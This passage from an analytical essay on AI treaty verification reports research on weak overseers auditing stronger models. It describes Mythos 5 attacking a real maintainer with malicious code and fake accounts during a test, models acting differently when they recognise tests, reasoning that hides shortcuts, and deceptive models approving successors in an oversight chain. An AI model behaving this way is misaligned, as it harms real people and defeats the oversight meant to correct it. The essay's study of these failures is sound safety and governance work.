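All four figures are also extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Simple lines may not hold that far beyond the data, and Engels and colleagues accept that Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like as well as ability. The researchers ran most of the games in early 2025, with models that are now old and that deceived because they were told to. The figures are better evidence that a large gap hurts oversight than of how often a particular inspector would fail in 2026.

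The Wargames result is the hardest to interpret. Another language model narrated each game and decided whether the AI had escaped, so its storytelling habits may have affected the results as much as either player's skill. In 12 percent of the games, the AI was trying to manipulate the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma.

### Where weaker overseers held up

In the backdoor game, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest reviewers. Better attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those written by weaker models. Some backdoors were still very hard to find, including one by ChatGPT-4o that only three of the reviewing models spotted.

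That is encouraging, but the scoring overstates how well the reviewers did. An attacker lost the round if it failed to produce a working backdoor in five attempts, so reviewers won some rounds only because the attacker failed. More capable attackers will fail this way less often. A reviewer that called every program suspicious would also never lose under these rules, but an inspector that did this under a treaty would accuse every honest developer.

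A simpler experiment shows that a weaker player can match a stronger one once both know the perfect strategy. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The researchers asked models to write programs that played this game. More capable models wrote better programs until they found the perfect strategy, and extra ability brought no benefit after that.

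Some parts of an inspector's job have a ceiling like this. For example, an old laptop can check that a model's files match an approved copy as reliably as the most advanced AI can. Deciding whether a model behaves well only while it is being tested has no known ceiling, and it is probably where a weak inspector would be most outmatched.

Debate may also help a weaker auditor. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a weak judge became more accurate by interacting with stronger models. The judge benefits because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method could fail if the debaters cooperated to mislead the judge.

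### Closing the gap in steps

An inspector doesn't have to confront the strongest system directly. It could check a slightly stronger model, which would then check a stronger one, and so on. Every check in the chain has to succeed. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, the chance of success is:

[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

D is the gap in general ability between the first inspector and the final target, n is the number of steps, and A is the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able. For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives these results:

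| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.3% | 0.3% (1 step) |
| 400 points | 3% | 25% (5 steps) |
| 800 points | 24% | 86% (6 steps) |

A chain therefore helps a lot in games that favour the overseer but not in evenly balanced ones. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, and they show that a chain could achieve little there.

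The formula also treats the steps as independent, but a deceptive model that passed one check would become the next inspector and could approve all the models after it without properly checking them. Under an international agreement, both governments would also have to accept each new inspector in the chain, which would repeat the delays of approving the first.

### Models that recognise a test

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test (AISI, *Incident Report*). The institute had given AI agents with internet access the same challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these 10 runs to its model Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the worst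 case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Ordinary network monitoring exposed all this, although it is far less capable than the agents, because their actions produced unusual traffic. It detected them only after they had acted, and harmful behaviour inside a test environment might not produce such traffic.

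In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the case in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used as its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

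Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behavior in just three models. An inspector that relied on interviews would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about several models. The mismatch doesn't show that the models were lying. The researchers suggest that training may have had less effect on how the models act in long tasks than on how they answer direct questions.

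Newer Anthropic models attacked less, and Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the runs whose reasoning the researchers analysed. But Opus 5.5 also wrote more often that someone might be testing it, and models that write this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these results because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not be confident in what they measured.

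A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of ten when it does not recognise a test. Twenty test runs would then expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only one run in a hundred, and the probability would fall to 18 percent. Repeating a test that the model recognised every time would not expose it.

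XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour. Both may have contributed, and tests that models recognise can't separate the two. Bad behaviour in these tests is more informative than good behaviour. In separate simulations in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such results as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated, because some models also write this in real use.

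In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research they were helping with, and confirmed no cases. The result is less reassuring because two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to do the work, which left fewer chances to see what they would have done.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

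Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may be the best help a weaker inspector has, because the inspector can read it without solving the problem itself. Evidence from 2026 shows that the text can be misleading.

During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An auditor who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

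The figures come from a single training run, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Even before the penalty, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. To decide how far to trust the text, an inspector would also need to know how the developer had trained the model, and that information would come largely from the developer's own declaration.

A model's reasoning can mislead even when it is open to inspection. In AISI's replays, models considered possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often argued on poor grounds that its target was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, say that one of the company's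 monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it.

### Searching millions of records

AI auditors have done better at searching very large collections of records for known kinds of problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it.

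Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

The first search failed because it never examined the right records, and a more capable reviewer would not necessarily have avoided that problem. The second was much more thorough, but it was tested on only four known cases. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, including older ones, so the result is little evidence of how well a weaker inspector would do.

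### What outside reviewers could establish

METR's own reviews rely on human experts, but they show how much evidence an outside inspector would have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

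This fairly light review used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't establish what a full inspection would find. But it shows that the low estimate depended heavily on what the models could not yet do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so they don't show how much the extra access mattered.

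Outsiders may also see less of the evidence than reviewers do. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Redactions had mattered less in METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

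Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that scores well on a safety benchmark is safe or has only learned in training how to pass it. A more capable inspector using the same benchmarks would have the same difficulty.

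## Which lessons carry over to AI inspectors

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet used an AI inspector to check a treaty, so researchers who want to design one have to learn from older inspectorates. Some lessons apply almost directly, because they concern how people hide things and misread the traces. Other lessons depend on physical properties of uranium and nerve agents that software doesn't have.

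### Looking for what nobody declared

Before 1991 the IAEA checked what Iraq had declared and missed its undeclared nuclear work. Baker and colleagues want checks under an AI agreement to cover undeclared work too. They warn that a state hiding a training run will choose the place where inspectors are least likely to notice it. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of secret data centres. A state that cheats carefully would then face about a 20 percent risk of being caught, and better checks on declared models wouldn't raise that risk.

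Large data centres leave traces, because thousands of chips running for months need a lot of electricity and cooling. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to find violations, including infrared images, electricity data and customs records. They also describe how a state could evade detection by burying the building, pumping its heat into a large body of water, putting it inside a power plant or using older chips. They conclude that no single method is foolproof and that inspectors should combine several.

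*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would move the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored sites. According to the commentary, this should be easy to verify for large data centres because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. The negotiators of the IAEA's standard agreement seem to have made a similar assumption about secret nuclear plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations for why the agreement left a gap around such plants. One is that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report them. Other explanations are that they thought most states could not build a complete nuclear industry alone, that governments would not accept far-reaching access, and that the IAEA had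 no good way to search anyway.

In Iraq the agencies did not do what the negotiators had expected. The coalition bombed the calutron plant at Tarmiya without knowing its purpose. A huge data centre is probably easier to recognise than that plant was, but its location doesn't reveal what people are doing inside.

Baker thinks inspectors could adapt nuclear material accounting to keep a similar balance for chips, and it helps that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. Chips are separate items that can carry serial numbers, so counting them is more like counting sealed cans than measuring plutonium in pipes. But the numbers are large. An estimate that Baker and colleagues cite put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of one leading chip at 1.5 to 2 million. The 500,000-chip difference would fill 100 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Manufacturers' own records would be much more accurate,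 but if inspectors lost track of only 1 percent of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 would still fill four data centres of that size.

### Cheating the expensive way

Iraq fooled experts partly by using methods they considered too costly or too dangerous. An AI inspector could be fooled the same way if it had learned about AI development mainly from leading companies. It might search for the newest chips in one enormous building while a government trained its model slowly on older chips at many small sites.

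Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether an organisation's declared work makes sense given its aims. For example, a big AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. UN inspectors correctly suspected Al Hakam because the economic case for making animal feed there was weak. But specialists used the same reasoning to dismiss calutrons, which no sensible company would have used to enrich uranium, and they were wrong. The test is useful for spotting a poor cover story, but inspectors shouldn't use it to rule out a method of cheating.

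Software that sorts computing jobs by type may have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. But that figure is for cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

An AI program that uses older chips is easier to notice, because they generally need more power for the same result. But Tarmiya also used a huge amount of power, and this became a useful clue only once inspectors were on the site.

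### Tests for known dangers

OPCW inspectors mainly look for listed chemicals. The AI equivalent of that list might be a set of agreed tests for known dangers, or a limit on the computing used in training. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) defends training limits for now because a big training run is fairly visible. But a training limit would miss the new abilities that, as Daley points out, a model can gain from extra computing while people are using it.

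The inspector would also need a standard for what counts as a violation. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day research sprint at which more than 20 teams applied its data on past treaties to AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by the team of Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, notes that sarin has no civilian use. A chemical inspector can therefore check whether it is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether an ability is dangerous.

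Nuclear inspectors have had clearer standards too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI, because research into models' internal workings doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

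An AI inspector could examine more than a chemist can while still protecting companies' secrets. The OPCW's restricted mode protects them by showing inspectors less. An AI inspector in a sealed environment could in principle examine everything, follow up odd results with new tests and still release only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues think AI agents might be able to do this kind of open-ended testing. If the developer could read the tests in advance, it could prepare the model to pass, so it would have to trust that tests it hasn't seen don't extract its secrets. Limiting the output to a yes or no helps, because very little can leak through it. But a "no" without reasons would be hard to defend before a political body like the IAEA's Board, which would want to know them.

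### Storing evidence for better methods

After Al Hakam, UNMOVIC advised inspectors to keep samples until better methods became available. For AI, the samples would be copies of models, training data and records of use. Inspectors can duplicate these files exactly and retest them as often as they like, whereas laboratory tests often use up part of a swipe sample.

Storage is also cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month costs on the order of 0.01 percent as much as running a large model on it. At the prices they use, even ten years of storage would add only about 2 percent to the cost of running the model.

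Confidentiality is a much bigger obstacle. The data may include medical records or state secrets, and Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days as one option. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might work out from data stored today. The inspected state therefore has reason to fear the same progress in methods that makes old samples valuable to inspectors.

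A compromise would leave the data with the developer. The developer would give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each record, and the inspectors would choose at random which records it must keep. The developer could not swap a record later without changing that record's fingerprint. If inspectors chose one record in 1,000 and a violation involved 3,000 records, they would have a 95 percent chance of preserving at least one of them. The method would not work for a violation that involved a single file.

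### Sources the inspected side does not control

Inspectors in Iraq relied heavily on suppliers' records, aerial images and defectors. Defectors also exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), which violated a treaty that had no inspectors.

For AI, Baker and colleagues would supplement technical checks with intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers, which need little new technology. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it, compared with about 10 percent for a group of 10.

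A determined cheat would involve few people, and automation may soon make that easier. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train their engineering AI systems to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but then at least one more person would know about the cheating.

Governments will also keep watching each other with satellites and other means of their own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with such surveillance, all in agreements between two parties. Including one in an AI treaty among many countries would be new.

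### Alarms, gaps and accusations

In North Korea and Syria, inspectors had good reason to be suspicious long before anyone could show what was missing. Baker and colleagues suggest steps for handling such cases under an AI agreement. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or records more closely. If that failed, they could seek access they don't normally have. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some data centres during the investigation. This would be expensive, and it would stop a violation in a declared data centre but not in a secret one.

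No OPCW member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger one automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would remove a real obstacle, but the alarms would have to be very reliable. If an agency checked 1,000 sites every day with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would get about ten false alarms a day. To get only one a month, it would need a rate of about 1 in 30,000.

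Many discrepancies will have harmless causes. If inspectors rerun a model to check a declared result, the answer may differ slightly because of rounding errors or because the computer was handling different requests at the same time. Nuclear operators face a similar problem with plutonium that clings to pipes, but AI developers can remove much more of the error. For example, they can record the random choices a model makes and do the calculations in whole numbers. Unexplained differences would then be more informative than most gaps in a nuclear account.

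Current AI models may be poor at judging whether a small difference means anything. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts direct AI research. The best human experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An inspector that rarely repeated its measurements would mistake noise for evidence, much as governments mistook gaps in Iraq's records for evidence of hidden weapons.

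Jaffe and Sherburn used a safer arrangement to catch models that cheated in their study. An AI auditor read the complete records of each run and flagged suspicious results, and the researchers confirmed every flag by hand before discarding any results. This manual step protects against false accusations, but it doesn't catch violations the auditor misses.

### Copying leaves no gap in the accounts

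A material balance can in principle reveal stolen plutonium, because less of it remains. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to detect, and a state has no way to prove that it has deleted every copy. Iraq had a similar problem when it tried to show that it had no more missiles, but missiles are much harder to duplicate and hide than files. Baker also sees no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling.

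Computing time is easier to account for, because a chip can't do two full jobs at once. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can estimate its actual use to within 5 percent, up to 360,000 chip-hours could go unexplained, the output of 500 chips running all month. In a country with 100 such data centres, the margin would equal the output of 50,000 chips. A very large reprocessing plant presents the same difficulty, because a small percentage error can hide a dangerous amount of material. But to exploit the margin in computing time, a cheat would have to coordinate work across many monitored data centres.

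This helps only until training ends. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues mostly leave small-scale use out of their scheme, though they are not sure it is harmless. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run late may therefore have nothing left to prevent. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

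### Models that respond to the inspector

Unlike uranium, an AI model may behave differently when it is inspected, since several recent models have recognised tests. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer could interfere too, by identifying an inspector's questions from their wording or network address and supplying prepared answers.

Testing an AI model is more like interviewing Iraqi officials, who had practised their stories, than like taking nuclear measurements. UN inspectors made progress in Iraq by checking officials' statements against records from foreign suppliers. An AI inspector could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with a random sample of its ordinary work. The comparison would not be perfect, because a model may also suspect it is being tested during ordinary work, but it would make behaving differently for inspectors much riskier.

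An inspected model could also try to mislead an AI inspector through the text it produces. Iraqi officials tried to mislead human inspectors, who reacted in different ways, but identical copies of one AI inspector would probably all fall for the same trick.

This limits how much inspectorates can gain by copying an AI inspector. Copies can cover more sites, but a second opinion requires a different inspector. Suppose an AI inspector misses 30 percent of violations. Three inspectors with that error rate whose errors are independent would all miss the same violation less than 3 percent of the time (0.3³), but three copies with the same blind spot would still miss it 30 percent of the time.

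Even so, copying AI inspectors would ease a serious shortage of inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspector would not leave for a better salary or reach a seven-year tenure limit. It might also cost less than a human one. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an average research run cost $282 with the best model and $9,123 with a human expert. These were research tasks, however, and an inspectorate would still need people to confirm what the AI found.

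### Six years against three months

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's program. The table compares that gap with other estimates of how fast inspection and AI change.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| From the discovery in Iraq to the Additional Protocol | 6 years |
| Developing chips that measure their own use and spreading them widely (Ansari) | 5½ to 8 years |
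| One cycle of AI capabilities (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | 6 to 24 months |
| Doubling of the quality of AI research results (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 14.6 months |
| Doubling of AI research efficiency since December 2025 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 3.0 months |

For the last two rows, Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments on a single chip. Efficiency compares the chip time a model needed to reach a given score with the chip time the best human expert on that task needed. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

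It is not credible that efficiency will keep doubling every three months for six years, which would mean 24 doublings, or growth of about 17 million-fold. The fast trend covers less than a year, and the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months. Improvement in the quality of the final results, however much chip time the models used, has shown no acceleration. If it continued at the same rate, the gain over six years would be roughly 30-fold.

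The measure also leaves out much of what researchers do. The models did not choose which problems to work on, and they could score their work quickly and clearly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, one leading model's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a truly new idea. They also did not measure how well models hide things or inspect one another, so the three-month figure doesn't show how fast an inspector would fall behind.

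It does show that some relevant abilities can change several times while governments negotiate one amendment. Baker found that the IAEA made changes fastest when it could adopt them by majority vote. Changes that each state had to ratify took years longer and still apply less widely. As a partial remedy, an AI agreement should give inspectors broad authority at the start and let them update their methods without a new treaty, which would help avoid the problems seen with the OPCW's lists.

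Hardware would be slow to change in any case. Ansari finds that the chip-based tools most useful for verifying a treaty are also the least developed. He suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

### Whether the analogy holds

Baker is cautiously optimistic that preparation could reduce the main problems of checking AI training to ones that governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they can expand quickly later. He notes that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures, but this is weak evidence because he knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat them. Even if inspectors had only a 37 percent chance of catching each attempt,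 they would catch three out of three about one time in 20. The record also leaves out any attempts that succeeded unnoticed.

In a 2025 study, Baker and colleagues say governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. They expect interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to be available first, and think cheats could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

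The Alva Myrdal Centre teams asked who should carry out inspections. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties relied on the parties inspecting each other. International bodies ran about half of the mechanisms in treaties with more parties, and 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. The team recommends that governments first oversee their own AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for a new organisation modelled on the OPCW that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

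These counts show what governments have agreed to, but not which arrangements detected cheating. They also suggest that an AI inspector shared by two rivals, such as the United States and China, would have little precedent. Each side might prefer to send its own inspectors.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes fast. Experts also disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study inspectors' mistakes, but a weaker reason to copy their institutions.

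Daley's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the technology worked. Better monitoring also reveals more about the inspected side's other activities. A government that fears this restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology alone, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

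Daley also doubts that the incentives are the same. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival.

Baker and Daley disagree mainly about whether inspectors can confirm compliance without learning much else. Baker's best example is from missile inspections, where American and Russian crews put soft covers over their warheads so that the other side could count them without seeing the design. Daley wants AI monitoring to reveal just as little beyond compliance, but he considers it unproven that anyone can do this against a determined state. He proposes that governments and companies test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban.
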